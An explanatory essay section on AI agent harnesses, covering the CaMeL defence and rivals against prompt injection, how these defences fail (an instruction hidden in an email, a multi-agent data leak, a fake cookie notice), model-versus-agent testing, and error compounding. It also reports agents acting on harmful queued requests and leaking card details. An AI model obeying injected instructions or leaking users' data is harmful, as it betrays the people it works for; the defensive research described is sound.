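Suppose an employee of the shop asks the agent to read a customer's email about order 4471 and refund the order if the policy allows. The email contains a hidden instruction to send $500 to another account. Following the description by Nikolaou and colleagues, CaMeL would handle the request like this:

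1. A "privileged" model receives the employee's request and the tool descriptions, but never the email. It writes a short program: fetch the email, extract the reason for the return, look up the order and, if it qualifies, refund the price paid to the original card.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. When it needs the reason for the return, it sends the email to a "quarantined" model, which has no tools and returns the reason in a fixed format.
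3. The interpreter tags every value with its source and with the people who may read it. A value computed from the email carries the email's tag.
4. Before each tool call, a policy written in code inspects the values and their tags, and allows or denies the call.

The hidden instruction reaches only the quarantined model. The instruction could corrupt the reason for the return, but the program has no step that sends $500, and nothing in the email can add one. If the program did take an account number from the email, the tag would show where the number came from, and the policy could block the payment.

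CaMeL assumes that the person giving the instructions is honest, which suits an agent that works for the shop's staff. An agent that talks to customers directly would need to treat their messages as untrusted data as well.

#### Results and cost

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) summarises CaMeL's results on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 office, banking, messaging and travel tasks with planted injections. CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks and kept task performance comparable. Later tests support the finding on attacks but show a much larger loss in task performance. *Trident* reports results on AgentDojo, and Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) tested CaMeL on *AgentDyn*, their own benchmark of 60 open-ended tasks.

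| Benchmark and model | Tasks completed, no defence | Tasks completed, CaMeL | Successful attacks, no defence | Successful attacks, CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4.1 | 82.5% | 42.3% | 34.1% | 0% |
| AgentDojo, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.6% | 46.4% | 0% | 0% |
| AgentDyn, GPT-4o | 53.3% | 0% | 37.8% | 0% |
| AgentDyn, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 51.7% | 0% | 20.6% | 0% |

Both groups have developed rival defences, though both used CaMeL's published code. CaMeL's perfect security on AgentDyn means little, since it completed none of the tasks. With Sonnet 4.5 on AgentDojo, CaMeL lowered task completion by 40 points and stopped no attacks, because the model already resisted them all. That result depends on the attacks being old. *The Devil in the Context* (2026) reports that a recent model without any defence resisted all the selected older attacks, but that 17.5% of newly written ones succeeded.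 CaMeL cut that rate to 2.5%, with a task completion rate of 27.5%.

CaMeL's design causes most of the lost tasks. The program must be written before the agent reads anything, which works for "pay the bill in this file" but not for "do what the caterer's email asks". *Trident* includes a benchmark of 45 tasks, nearly all of which depend on what the agent reads. With GPT-4.1, CaMeL completed 116 of 1,215 runs. In 574 runs, its policy blocked a call because it depended on untrusted data, even though the call contained nothing from the attacker. In another 377, the quarantined model failed to extract what the program needed.

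Kolluri and colleagues think such comparisons understate the benefit of this kind of defence. The undefended agent in these tests acts without approval, while real products usually ask a person before consequential actions. A harness that tracks untrusted data needs to ask only when an action breaks a policy. In their AgentDojo tests of related designs, even basic tracking cut the number of approvals by a factor of up to 1.5 without reducing the number of tasks completed. The argument is a good one for agents that already wait for a person's approval, but it doesn't apply to agents that must work unattended.

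#### Later versions

Trident lets a little of the untrusted data influence the plan. Its planning model can't read the email, but it can send another model closed questions, such as whether the email contains an invoice or which of three vendors sent it. The harness counts a yes-or-no answer as one bit of information and a choice among three vendors as log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits. If the answers are limited to b bits in total, an attacker who controls the email can steer the agent onto at most 2^b courses of action, with everything else held fixed.

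The median run on Trident's own benchmark used 19 to 26 bits for answers alone. Even 19 bits can encode more than 500,000 different answers, so the limit on bits is loose, and the protection in the tests came from the payment rules, human review and hiding the text. Trident completed 54% to 74% of the tasks under attack, depending on the model. No attack succeeded when the tests assumed that a human reviewer rejects every request that shows the attacker's action.

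CaMeL's protection can also fail when agents work together. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) connected three CaMeL agents: a coordinator, one that read a database of job applicants, and one that sent messages. An instruction hidden in the database didn't change the first two agents' plans. But the coordinator pasted a summary of the data into its request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as trusted and emailed the applicants' details to the attacker. Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by sending instructions and data through separate channels.

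They also found that ordinary CaMeL lowered task success on a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks by 21.6 points on average across five models, but by only 13.4 points with the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. A stronger model can anticipate more of the situations the program will have to handle, so how well this harness compensates for a model's weaknesses depends partly on the model.

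*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts the CaMeL design to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The adapted design kept up to 57% of frontier models' performance. Its planner writes branches in advance for whatever might appear on the screen, such as a cookie notice, and an attacker can exploit those branches. In one attack, a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement sent the agent to the attacker's website, even though every step the agent took was in the plan.

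### Mistakes that no rule can catch

CaMeL works because software can track where a value came from. The other checks also need something independent of the model to compare its output with, such as a price, a date or a stored "yes". For many mistakes, there is nothing to compare against. *Trident* examines 48 randomly chosen failed runs. In 27, the planner chose the wrong record, value or tool, and in 18 the reading model answered incorrectly or the planner stopped early. Only one run failed because the agent needed text that the design kept hidden.

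A misread request can pass every check on the refund agent. Suppose a customer has bought two different pairs of headphones at $96 each and writes, "The second pair is fine, I'd like to return the other." If the model selects the second pair for return, the checks still pass, because the amount and the card are right, the order is recent enough, and the customer has agreed to a refund of $96. The harness could reduce the risk by naming the item in the confirmation question, if the customer reads it.

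Poor judgement is harder for the surrounding software to catch, such as when the model misjudges whether the headphones in a photograph arrived broken. If a simple rule could settle that question, the builder wouldn't need a model for it.

Most of these measures also miss wrong refusals, because they act only when the model outputs a tool call. If the model misunderstands a complaint in Swahili and turns down a valid refund, there is no payment to check. The builder could have a person review a sample of refusals.

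### When the checker is another model

A second model could make judgements that rules cannot. Li and colleagues tested three small models trained to detect injections. Two of them, ProtectAI and PIGuard, blocked so much harmless text that agents completed at most 12% of tasks even with no attack present. The third, PromptGuard2, barely affected normal work, but 27% of attacks on GPT-4o still succeeded, compared with 38% without a defence. Detection is difficult partly because useful instructions resemble malicious ones. For example, an agent should follow a checkout page's instruction to log in first.

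Some model-based checkers do better. PromptArmor uses a general language model to find and remove injected instructions. With it, the new attacks in *The Devil in the Context* succeeded 7.5% of the time, and task completion stayed at 90%. CaMeL let fewer attacks through, but far fewer tasks were completed. A builder might reasonably choose PromptArmor for an agent that drafts replies and CaMeL for one that moves money.

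An attacker can also manipulate a checker through the text it reads. Progent, another defence, has a model write the agent's permissions and update them as tool results arrive, so an attacker's text can influence them. In *Trident*'s tests on its own benchmark, between 7.0% and 41.8% of attacks on Progent succeeded when every update was approved. Trident's rule-writing model never receives tool results. Even without an attacker, a checker that runs on the same model as the agent may make the same mistakes.

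### Defects that the harness adds

A harness can cause failures even when the model makes no mistake. Zhang and colleagues' stronger harnesses retry a tool call after a timeout, which is sensible for reading a file. But if the payment system sends the $96 refund and its confirmation times out, a retry sends another $96. The builder can prevent this by giving each refund a unique reference, so the payment system ignores the duplicate.

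CaMeL's interpreter has also had faults. Peters-Gill and colleagues discuss two that *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), which presents a mathematical model of such agents, had identified. The first is that the interpreter can leave a value marked as trusted even though the value depends on an untrusted condition. For example, a program might set "eligible" to "no" and change it to "yes" only if an email mentions damage. If the email doesn't mention damage, the "no" is still marked as trusted, even though it depends on what the email said. The second fault is that CaMeL retries after failures, and the pattern of failures can leak information.

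A fixed plan can also remove a chance to notice mistakes. In several of Peters-Gill and colleagues' runs, one agent couldn't find data for the requested machine or dates and returned data for a similar machine or similar dates instead. The coordinating agent's program already existed, so the program could continue with the wrong data.

The assumptions in a harness also go out of date as models improve, according to Anthropic engineers cited by Zhang and colleagues. A check that last year's model needed may only slow down its successor. Zhang and colleagues don't expect harnesses to disappear, though. They point out that Anthropic redesigned parts of Claude Code's harness as its models improved instead of removing them.

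### What software can remove, reduce or leave untouched

In this table, "remove" means that the weakness can no longer cause a wrong action, provided that the harness itself works correctly.

| Weakness | What software can do | In the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Malformed tool calls | Remove | The harness rejects the call, though the task may still fail |
| Wrong figures that a database holds | Remove | Code looks up the price paid |
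| Skipped confirmation | Remove | The refund tool stays locked until the harness has stored the customer's agreement |
| Prompt injection that adds new actions | Remove if the request fixes the steps, otherwise reduce | The plan comes before the email, or caps and approvals limit the damage |
| Fabricated facts | Reduce | The policy is in the context, but the model may still contradict it |
| Details lost in a long history | Reduce | Important facts have their own records |
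| Deference to the customer | Reduce | A date check blocks late refunds, but a false claim about damage can still succeed |
| Shortcuts | Reduce | A case counts as closed only after a payment or a written refusal, but the model may refuse too readily |
| Misread requests | Reduce | The confirmation question names the item and the amount |
| Misjudged photographs | Leave untouched | A person has to decide |
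| Wrong refusals, including those due to language | Leave mostly untouched | A person can review a sample |
| Wrong answers in confident wording | Leave mostly untouched | The harness can catch only those that conflict with a record |

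## The view that only the assembled agent can be judged

When the refund agent pays out the list price, its model has confused two prices and its harness has let the call through. Either a better model or a better harness would have prevented the mistake, so there may be no single part to blame. On the third view, capability and safety belong to the assembled agent, meaning a particular model in a particular harness and setting, such as one shop with its own customers, records and payment system. A model-only test still measures something real, but it doesn't show the builder whether the assembled agent is capable and safe.

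Some invented figures make the claim more precise. Suppose a builder tries two models in two harnesses and records the share of refund cases that each combination handles correctly:

| | Harness A | Harness B |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 80% | 60% |
| Model 2 | 70% | 75% |

Model 1 is better in harness A and worse in harness B, so which model is better depends on the harness. Statisticians call this an interaction. If Model 2 had scored 50% in harness B, Model 1 would have led by ten points in both, and a test in either harness would have ranked the models correctly for the other. The view therefore requires interactions to be common and large enough to change what a builder should choose, but it can be true even if the model matters a lot.

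### Why safety may depend on context

The best-known argument for this view is about safety. In *AI safety is not a model property*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) start with phishing, in which a fraudulent email tricks someone into opening a harmful link. The email can be as ordinary as a request to click a link before a deadline. The harm comes from the linked web page, which the model doesn't have access to when it writes the email. The only way to make a model refuse to write phishing emails is to make it refuse to write any emails, which would block a lot of honest work.

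Narayanan and Kapoor extend the argument to disinformation. Even if a model never produced a false sentence, someone could have it summarise true news stories and then add misleading context separately. In both cases the model lacks the information needed to tell a harmful use from a harmless one. They conclude that, with a few exceptions, safety questions "cannot be asked and answered at the levels of models alone". The exceptions are outputs that are a problem however they are used, such as sexual images of children. They want most defences against other harms placed where those harms would occur, as email scanners are.

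The essay is mainly about misuse, though, and most inherited limitations are accidents. Narayanan and Kapoor think their argument applies to many accidents, and to reward hacking and prompt injection, but "less strongly". They accept that studying the model makes sense where people rely too much on its legal or medical advice.

The argument assumes that the model lacks context, so how far it applies to the refund agent depends on what the harness shows the model. Here the harness supplies the policy, the order record and the conversation, so if the model still picks the wrong price, missing context doesn't explain the error. But the same call to refund $96 on order 4471 is correct if the parcel arrived 21 days ago and breaks the policy if it arrived 41 days ago. The model also can't recognise a fraudster who makes one plausible claim from each of six accounts, because every conversation looks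 normal. The shop would have to compare the accounts. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar point about misuse in general, which is easier to detect afterwards from an account's hundreds of requests than from any one of them.

A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024), accepts several of these points but rejects the general rule. It argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or its deployment, and that blanket statements that exclude either are unhelpful. The two positions are closer than the titles suggest, since Narayanan and Kapoor don't regard safety training as useless. A person can consistently believe that training a model to resist injections lowers the risk in most harnesses and that no test of that model shows a given agent to be safe. A builder can act on both beliefs by choosing the more resistant model and still testing the agent.

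### What researchers and builders need from a test

*AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two reasons for testing capability. Researchers want to know whether a change in training or design has improved a model, while builders want to know which system to use in their product and at what cost. A test that serves the first purpose well can mislead anyone who uses it for the second.

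Kapoor and colleagues give the example of NovelQA, a benchmark of questions about novels that run from 50,000 to more than a million words. The benchmark gives the model a whole novel and all the questions about it at once. Somebody using a product would ask one question at a time, and the system would have to process the novel again for each. They compared giving the model the whole novel with retrieving only the relevant passages, and found the two about equally accurate. Retrieval cost half as much under NovelQA's rules, but less than a twentieth as much when questions were asked one at a time. A builder who relied on the benchmark would have missed most of the saving, even though the benchmark was a good test of the models.

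Testing a complete agent doesn't necessarily show how well it will work outside the test. In 2024 the leading agent on WebArena, a benchmark of 812 tasks on copies of real websites, was STeP, with a score of 35.8%. Its harness contained procedures that its developers had written for the benchmark's tasks. To open a user's profile on a discussion site, for example, it added the user's name to the page address in a fixed format. If the site changed that format, the agent would fail even though its model and harness were the same. Kapoor and colleagues examined 17 agent benchmarks and found that only five held back, or planned to hold back, the right kind of unseen material to expose such shortcuts.

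An agent's performance also depends on the people who work with it. Most agent benchmarks test the agent alone, so they miss the effect of a user's corrections. Kapoor and colleagues cite an experiment in which simple human feedback raised GPT-4's success on hard programming problems from 0% to over 86%. An agent that looks useless on its own could be quite useful to a person who checks its work. Similarly, a refund agent that works well beside an experienced clerk might do badly overnight, when no clerk is there to correct it.

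### Models and harnesses that fit badly

If models and harnesses interact, the effect should appear when researchers vary both. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reports 21,730 agent runs, with nine models on nine benchmarks. In one benchmark, Online Mind2Web, agents carry out tasks on live websites. Claude models did better on it with the Browser-Use harness, while OpenAI's models did better with SeeAct, which works from screenshots. The gap between a Claude model and an OpenAI model therefore changed with the harness. A model-only score can't predict such a change, because it is the same whichever harness the builder picks.

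Other results also depended on the combination. In 21 of 36 comparisons, a higher reasoning setting did not improve accuracy. A harness written for the task usually beat a general-purpose one, winning 11 of 12 comparisons on a software-repair benchmark and 9 of 12 on one about reproducing research papers, but not with every model. These results support testing each pairing of model and harness, but they are a poor guide to choosing a harness for a current model because the models tested date from 2025.

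Some failures come only from how the parts are combined. The instructions in AssistantBench, a set of web research tasks, required the agent to return an empty answer if it couldn't find the information. The harness's instructions required it to return an answer in any case and to mark the attempt as unsuccessful in a separate field. Models sometimes responded by explaining why they had no answer, which the benchmark scored as a wrong answer. Each instruction was reasonable, and the model's response was a fair attempt to follow both.

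*TreasuryQA Bench* (2026), which tests agents on an archive of scanned financial records, reports a similar case with current models. An upload tool was described as accepting files from the agent's own computer, but it ran on a remote server that couldn't read them. Of the 411 calls the server rejected, 225 came from the agent built on Grok and 123 from the one built on GLM, together 85% of the total. The description was false for all the agents, but some acted on it far more often than others.

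The counts can't separate the effect of those two models from the effect of their harnesses, because the benchmark ran different models in different harnesses (Claude in Claude Code, for instance, and GLM in one called Pi). A model-only test doesn't include the tool's description, so it would have missed the fault, which the builder could fix by rewriting one sentence.

Even the model can change without the builder's knowledge. Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers replaced a model with another version under the same name, and some resellers served compressed versions by default. A test of the assembled agent is therefore valid only for the version the provider was serving at the time.

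### Four ways to process 44 invoices

A much smaller experiment is closer to the decision an ordinary builder faces. The World Economic Forum's *Why the most advanced AI models are not always the best choice* (2026), by Rui Yang Teo, describes tests at a company that handles more than $75 billion in supplier invoices a year. Teo and a co-author built a system of agents that investigates invoice errors, resolves them if it can and otherwise passes them to a person. They ran the system with four combinations of models on the same 44 test invoices. The study is probably Teo's master's project at MIT, which the university's profile *Rui Yang Teo* describes as work on agents for accounts payable at a large healthcare company.

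The premium combination paired the strongest reasoning model available with a premium model for reading documents. It came last:

| Combination | Invoices resolved without a person |
|---|---|
| Premium | 91% (40 of 44) |
| Budget | 95% (42 of 44) |
| Mid-tier | 100% (44 of 44) |

All the failures came from one task, spotting duplicate invoices, which required the agent to weigh five competing rules. Teo reports that the most capable model hedged on borderline matches that a more constrained model flagged.

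This is weak evidence that stronger models are worse at invoices. Only four invoices separate the premium combination from the mid-tier one. If the two were equally good, and each of those invoices was equally likely to count against either, all four would count against the same one one time in eight. The measure also penalizes caution, because an agent that sends a doubtful duplicate to a person hasn't resolved it, even though that is a much less serious failure than paying a supplier twice. Teo says the sample is small and the results are not a final ranking. They do show that a builder can't assume the most expensive combination will do best.

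Another result from the same tests supports the third view better. One combination kept the premium reasoning model but used a cheaper model to read the documents. It used about 68% more computation per invoice because the reasoning model had to clean up messier text before working on the problem. The models' individual prices wouldn't have shown this, since the extra work appeared only when one model received the other's output.

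Teo also compared a fixed sequence of agents with a design in which a supervising agent could send work back for another try. The supervised version was slower and used more computation but resolved the same invoices. However, the test invoices contained clearly defined errors, and Teo expects that a second try might matter more on ambiguous ones.

The setting can vary widely even within the company, which reports that one regional division processes 97% of its invoices without a person and another only 67%. Obstacles to automation include suppliers with several bank accounts, inconsistent tax treatment and credit notes that existing systems can't handle. An agent tested on invoices from the first division could do much worse in the second, even with the same model and harness.

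### Predicting an agent's score from 100 cheap questions

The evidence so far favours the third view, but it consists mostly of cases where something went wrong. A fairer test is whether a model's results when tested alone predict how well agents built on it perform. If capability belonged only to the assembled agent, such predictions should fail.

In *PACE*, Song, Sutawika and colleagues (2026) looked for 100 questions, out of more than 44,000, on which a model's results would predict the scores of agents built on it. They had scores for 14 models on 19 model-only benchmarks, which cover skills such as logic, planning, short programming problems and reading images. They also had scores on four agent benchmarks for agents built on the same models, all run in the OpenHands harness.

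The method first gives each question a relevance score, which is the rank correlation between the models' results on the question and their scores as agents, ignoring the sign. A rank correlation is 1 when two orderings agree completely, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. A logic puzzle would be highly relevant if the six models with the highest agent scores solved it and the rest failed.

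Relevance alone could select 100 questions that all capture the same thing. Song and colleagues therefore also calculate each question's leverage, a measure of how much it contributes to the main patterns in the whole table of models and questions. Some of the 100 places go to the questions with the highest relevance, and the others to those with the highest value of:

leverage × relevance

A regression then turns the answers into a prediction. If x₁ to x₁₀₀ are a model's scores on the chosen questions, its predicted score as an agent is a weighted sum:

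predicted score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₀₀x₁₀₀

The fitting procedure chooses weights that keep the squared errors small for models whose agent scores are known. With 100 weights and so few models, it could match the known scores almost perfectly and still predict badly for other models, so it also penalises large weights. Song and colleagues fit separate predictions for the two groups of questions and average them. They also randomly resample the agent benchmarks' tasks 300 times so that the weights don't depend too much on a few tasks.

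To test the method, they left out one model, chose the questions and weights using the other 13, and predicted the missing model's score. They repeated this for all 14:

| Agent benchmark | What the agent does | Mean error (points) | Rank correlation | Better of two models picked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | Answers research questions using the web | 5.8 | 0.79 | 83% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixes bugs in real software | 2.1 | 0.67 | 79% |
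| SWE-bench Multimodal | Fixes bugs reported with images | 2.2 | 0.89 | 85% |
| SWT-Bench | Writes tests that expose bugs | 5.1 | 0.89 | 90% |
| Average | | 3.8 | 0.81 | 84% |

A hundred questions, asked without tools or an agent loop, were enough to pick the better of two models for an agent about five times in six. This is a serious problem for the strong form of the third view. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, a question from most of the model-only benchmarks also costs less than two cents, while a full run of SWE-bench Verified costs about $600.

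PACE's results on SWE-bench Verified are weaker than its small mean error of 2.1 points makes them look. Song and colleagues also tried a simpler statistical method, which had a mean error of only 2.8 points even though its ranking of the models was close to random, with a correlation of 0.15. The models' scores must have been so close together that almost any sensible guess would land near them. The ranking matters more to a builder choosing between two good models, and PACE's ranking had a correlation of 0.67, or 0.39 without the random redrawing of tasks. The 84% average has a similar weakness, because it includes pairs of models so far apart that the choice is easy.

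For SWE-bench Verified, 63 of the 100 selected questions came from benchmarks of visual puzzles and web-page images, although the agent's task involves only text. Song and colleagues explain that these questions separated the leading models most sharply, whereas most of the models could already answer the direct programming questions. The prediction therefore seems to depend largely on general differences between models that also appear in visual puzzles. If a developer improved a model's vision but not its programming, the predicted score could rise while the agent's actual score stayed the same.

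Song and colleagues warn that the prediction error may grow when a new model differs from the ones used for fitting. Their 14 models include GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, so a builder who wants a prediction for GPT-6.2 Astra would need to update that group first. Song and colleagues give no margins of error for their main results. A developer who knew the 100 questions could also train a model to answer them.

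The study's most important limit for the dispute between the three views is that it used only one harness, OpenHands. Differences between agents therefore had to come from the models or from how well each model suited OpenHands. The study shows that model-only tests can predict much of that difference, but not whether the same 100 questions would rank the models correctly in another harness. An interaction like the one between Claude models and Browser-Use could make that ranking wrong.

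### From refusing in a chat to acting with tools

Testing a model in conversation may predict an agent's safety less well than its capability. Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to send a customer's refund to their own card instead. The purpose is obvious, and the model refuses. An agent might receive the same request as one of 40 items in a queue, with an order number, a card number and an instruction to clear the queue by noon. The model then has to notice the problem among routine work. The 2026 Singapore Consensus reports that agents are often more willing than chatbots to carry out harmful requests, which is consistent with this.

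A model might refuse 90% of harmful requests both in a chat and as an agent, but refuse different ones, so a builder needs to compare the results for each request as well as the overall refusal rates. An agent can also appear safe because it is incompetent. If it tries to make the fraudulent refund but gets the format of the call wrong, no money moves, even though the agent didn't refuse. A later version may get the format right, so a useful comparison has to record attempts separately from completed actions.

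Prompt injection tests give some evidence of how far an agent's safety depends on its model. In *Trident*'s AgentDojo tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted every attack without a defence and GPT-4.1 did not, but with CaMeL no attack succeeded against either model. The choice of model therefore mattered a great deal without CaMeL and made no visible difference with it, which is the kind of interaction the third view predicts. But a builder who chose Sonnet 4.5 because it resisted attacks without a defence would have seen no successful attacks in either setup.

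The assembled agent's score can also hide safety problems. Kapoor and colleagues used a language model to search the logs of their runs and found agents that had booked flights with the wrong credit card. They point out that a web benchmark gives zero both to an agent that declines to answer and to one that leaks the user's card details while trying. Two refund agents that each fail 5% of cases could differ greatly in safety if one passes those cases to a person and the other pays strangers. The builder has to check what the agent did in the runs it failed, and preferably in some it passed.

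The usefulness of a conversation test also depends on how well safety training carries over to new situations. A good result in a chat is a reason to expect good behaviour with tools if training a model to behave well in conversation changes its behaviour generally, but has little bearing on the agent if the training changes behaviour only in situations like those it covered.

Anthropic has evidence for both possibilities. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov and colleagues trained older Claude models to advise people facing ethical dilemmas. The models' misbehaviour fell to about zero on a test that put them in fictional dilemmas, so learning to give advice had changed what they did. Training on stories about well-behaved AI systems and on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow also helped. Training on cases that closely resembled the test raised the test score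 but did not improve results in separate audits.

That last result should worry anyone who relies on a published safety score. Two models could get the same score, one because training changed its behaviour broadly and the other because it was trained on cases similar to those in the test. Only the first is likely to behave as well inside an agent, and readers can't tell from the score alone which kind of model they have.

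Jack Lindsey was more pessimistic in a December 2026 update from Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models. Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often affect only narrow contexts. This is compatible with the work of Kutasov and colleagues, who found that the kind of training affects the result and measured the largest improvement on a single test. Together, the findings suggest that safe behaviour can carry over from conversation to action, but that a builder has no good reason to assume it has done so in a particular model.

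### What a test of the model alone can screen for

Model-only tests are most useful for ruling out candidates. If a model often misreads photographs of damaged goods, or misunderstands complaints in Swahili, the refund agent will probably make the same mistakes, because the harness has nothing to check them against. A builder can find this out in an afternoon without connecting the model to anything. The same is true of fabricated answers to questions about the shop's policy and badly formed tool calls, which a test can request without running them. PACE adds that model-only questions can separate strong candidates from weak ones for a given harness, if the gap between them is wide and the candidates resemble the models used to fit the predictions.

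A builder can conclude much less from a model passing a test on its own than from it failing one. A model that answers every policy question correctly may still skip the customer's confirmation, act on a false tool description, or receive conflicting instructions. It may also carry out a fraudulent request from a queue that it would refuse in a chat. A model-only test also cannot show what a resolved case will cost, as the example of the invoice agent with the cheap document reader showed. To check for these problems and measure the cost, the builder has to run the assembled agent on cases from the setting where it will work.

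It remains unclear how often the harness changes which model is best, largely because few studies have run the same models in the same set of harnesses. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) analyses 29,923 runs from the leaderboard that Kapoor and colleagues started, covering 54 models and 13 harnesses. Many possible combinations are missing because agent tests are expensive, and only nine of the models appear on every benchmark. Statistical methods can partly separate the effects of model and harness in such data, but they can't determine how a particular model would have done in a harness it was never run in.

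A study that settled the matter would run every model in every harness. Testing ten models in five harnesses, with five attempts at each of 200 tasks, would take 50,000 runs and cost roughly $92,000 at the 2025 leaderboard's average of about $1.84 a run. The researchers would also give the ten models a set of questions that test the model alone. They would choose these questions using the results from one harness, then use the models' answers to predict the rankings in the other four.

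A safety test would need three versions of each harmful request: a question in a chat, a request for a single tool call that is never executed, and a full task with working tools in a sealed test environment. If a model refused the first two and attempted the third, the loop or the surrounding task would be the likely cause. If it refused the question but produced the single tool call, the change in behavior would have occurred before the loop began, and a simple test of the model alone could catch it.

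## Whether small errors add up over long tasks

A refund takes only four outputs from the agent's model, but a coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls before it finishes. If the model gets 99% of steps right and a single mistake spoils the job, most long jobs will fail. The same model could work reliably for much longer if the agent can notice and repair its mistakes. Researchers disagree about which is true of real agents. A short test of a model is a poor guide to its performance on a long task unless the builder knows how errors combine.

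### The compounding formula

Suppose a task has n steps and the model gets each one right with probability p. Suppose also that the errors are independent, so one mistake makes the next neither more nor less likely, and that nothing repairs a mistake. The chance of a run without errors is then p multiplied by itself n times:

P(success) = pⁿ

Setting this to one half and taking logarithms gives the length at which the agent fails as often as it succeeds:

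n = ln 0.5 / ln p

| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | Success falls to half at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% | 693 steps |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 6,931 steps |

Models that are 99% and 99.9% accurate score almost the same on a test of single questions, but the second can handle tasks ten times as long. The difference matters little for the refund agent, because even at 99% per output, its four outputs are all correct 96% of the time. A thousand refunds are also separate short tasks, so a mistake in one doesn't affect the others.

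Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, made the best-known pessimistic argument from this formula. His lecture slides, *Objective-Driven AI* (2024), apply it to single tokens. If each token has probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. LeCun concluded that models that produce one token at a time are "doomed" and that the problem is "not fixable (without a major redesign)". In another version of the slide, quoted in PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*, he states that the formula assumes independent errors. *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025) notes that LeCun called this a strong assumption in a 2024 interview.

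The mathematics of the error-compounding argument is correct, as *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (2026) accepts. If each token has a 0.1% chance of being wrong, the chance of a correct answer falls to half after about 700 tokens, roughly a page of text. But the post disputes the argument's assumptions that the error rate is constant and that errors are independent.

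The formula also does not account for corrected mistakes. A model that writes out its reasoning can reach a wrong answer, reconsider and correct it, as a participant in the discussion of *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed* pointed out. An agent's tools can also help it notice mistakes. If the refund agent looks up order 4417 instead of 4471, the database returns another customer's order, and the model may well realise that something is wrong.

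If an agent succeeds on half of its 100,000-token runs without repairing any errors, its model can make only about seven fatal errors per million tokens. So an agent with that success rate either makes such errors extremely rarely or repairs most of them, and the success rate alone isn't enough to tell which.

### Repairs and votes

If an agent repairs a share r of its errors, the error rate that matters is:

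effective error rate = (1 − p) × (1 − r)

If an agent makes errors on 1% of steps and repairs 90% of those errors, its effective error rate is 0.1%, and the task length at which its success rate falls to half rises from 69 steps to 693. Good checks can therefore extend the length of tasks an agent can complete as much as using a model that makes a tenth of the errors.

But the repair has to come in time. Noticing at step 8 that the refund should have been $96 doesn't recover the $24 already sent at step 7. Checks can also introduce errors. If the same check turned 0.5% of correct steps into wrong ones, the effective error rate would be about 0.6%, and the chance of success would fall to 50% after 116 steps.

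Voting is another way to remove errors. Suppose a model answers correctly 90% of the time and the harness takes the majority answer from three independent attempts. All three are right 72.9% of the time (0.9³), and exactly two are right 24.3% of the time (3 × 0.9² × 0.1), so the vote is right 97.2% of the time.

A vote can't correct an error that all three attempts share. If the model always misreads a particular clause of the refund policy, all three attempts will misread it and the vote will return the wrong answer. Suppose each attempt is still right 90% of the time, but in 5% of cases all three share a mistake, and the remaining errors are independent. The vote is then right only 94.2% of the time.

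### Do earlier mistakes cause later ones?

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested whether the error rate stays constant in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They gave models a dictionary of five-letter English words, each with a whole number between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, so it measured only whether models can keep carrying out simple instructions.

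Nearly all the models were close to perfect on the first turn, but even the best in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake in more than half of its runs within 15 turns. A model with a constant accuracy of 99% per turn would have taken 69 turns to reach that failure rate, so accuracy on individual turns was falling as the runs got longer.

Either the growing context or the model's own earlier mistakes could explain this. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the history to contain a chosen share of wrong totals and measured accuracy at turn 100. With an error-free history, the largest models were still nearly perfect, so length alone hardly affected them. But their accuracy fell as the share of wrong totals rose.

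Earlier mistakes therefore made later ones more likely, which the paper calls self-conditioning. A plausible reason is that after many wrong sums, another wrong sum is the more probable continuation. Granite's 20 malformed tool calls in a row on KAMI fit this explanation. The simple formula is too optimistic for models that behave this way.

But the effect disappeared in "thinking" models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to write out their reasoning before they answer. At turn 100, Qwen3's thinking versions were as accurate when every earlier answer in the context was wrong as when every one was right. The training may have made them more likely to give the right answer rather than a likely continuation. Removing their reasoning from earlier turns, as the set-up did, may also have helped. For models without this training, deleting old turns from the context reduced the problem,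 but telling the model to check its own answers did not fully solve it.

In another experiment, the models had to add many numbers in a single turn, and the score was the largest count at which they were still right at least 80% of the time. Without written reasoning, even the very large DeepSeek-V3 could not get past six. These are the results for four models that reasoned first:

| Model (2025) | Numbers added in one turn | Error rate per step that would give this result |
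|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 0.01% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 | 0.05% |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 0.06% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 0.19% |

The last column uses the compounding formula, so it includes only the errors that remain after any corrections the model makes in its reasoning. A test of 100 single additions could hardly distinguish the top two models, though one completed five times as many steps as the other.

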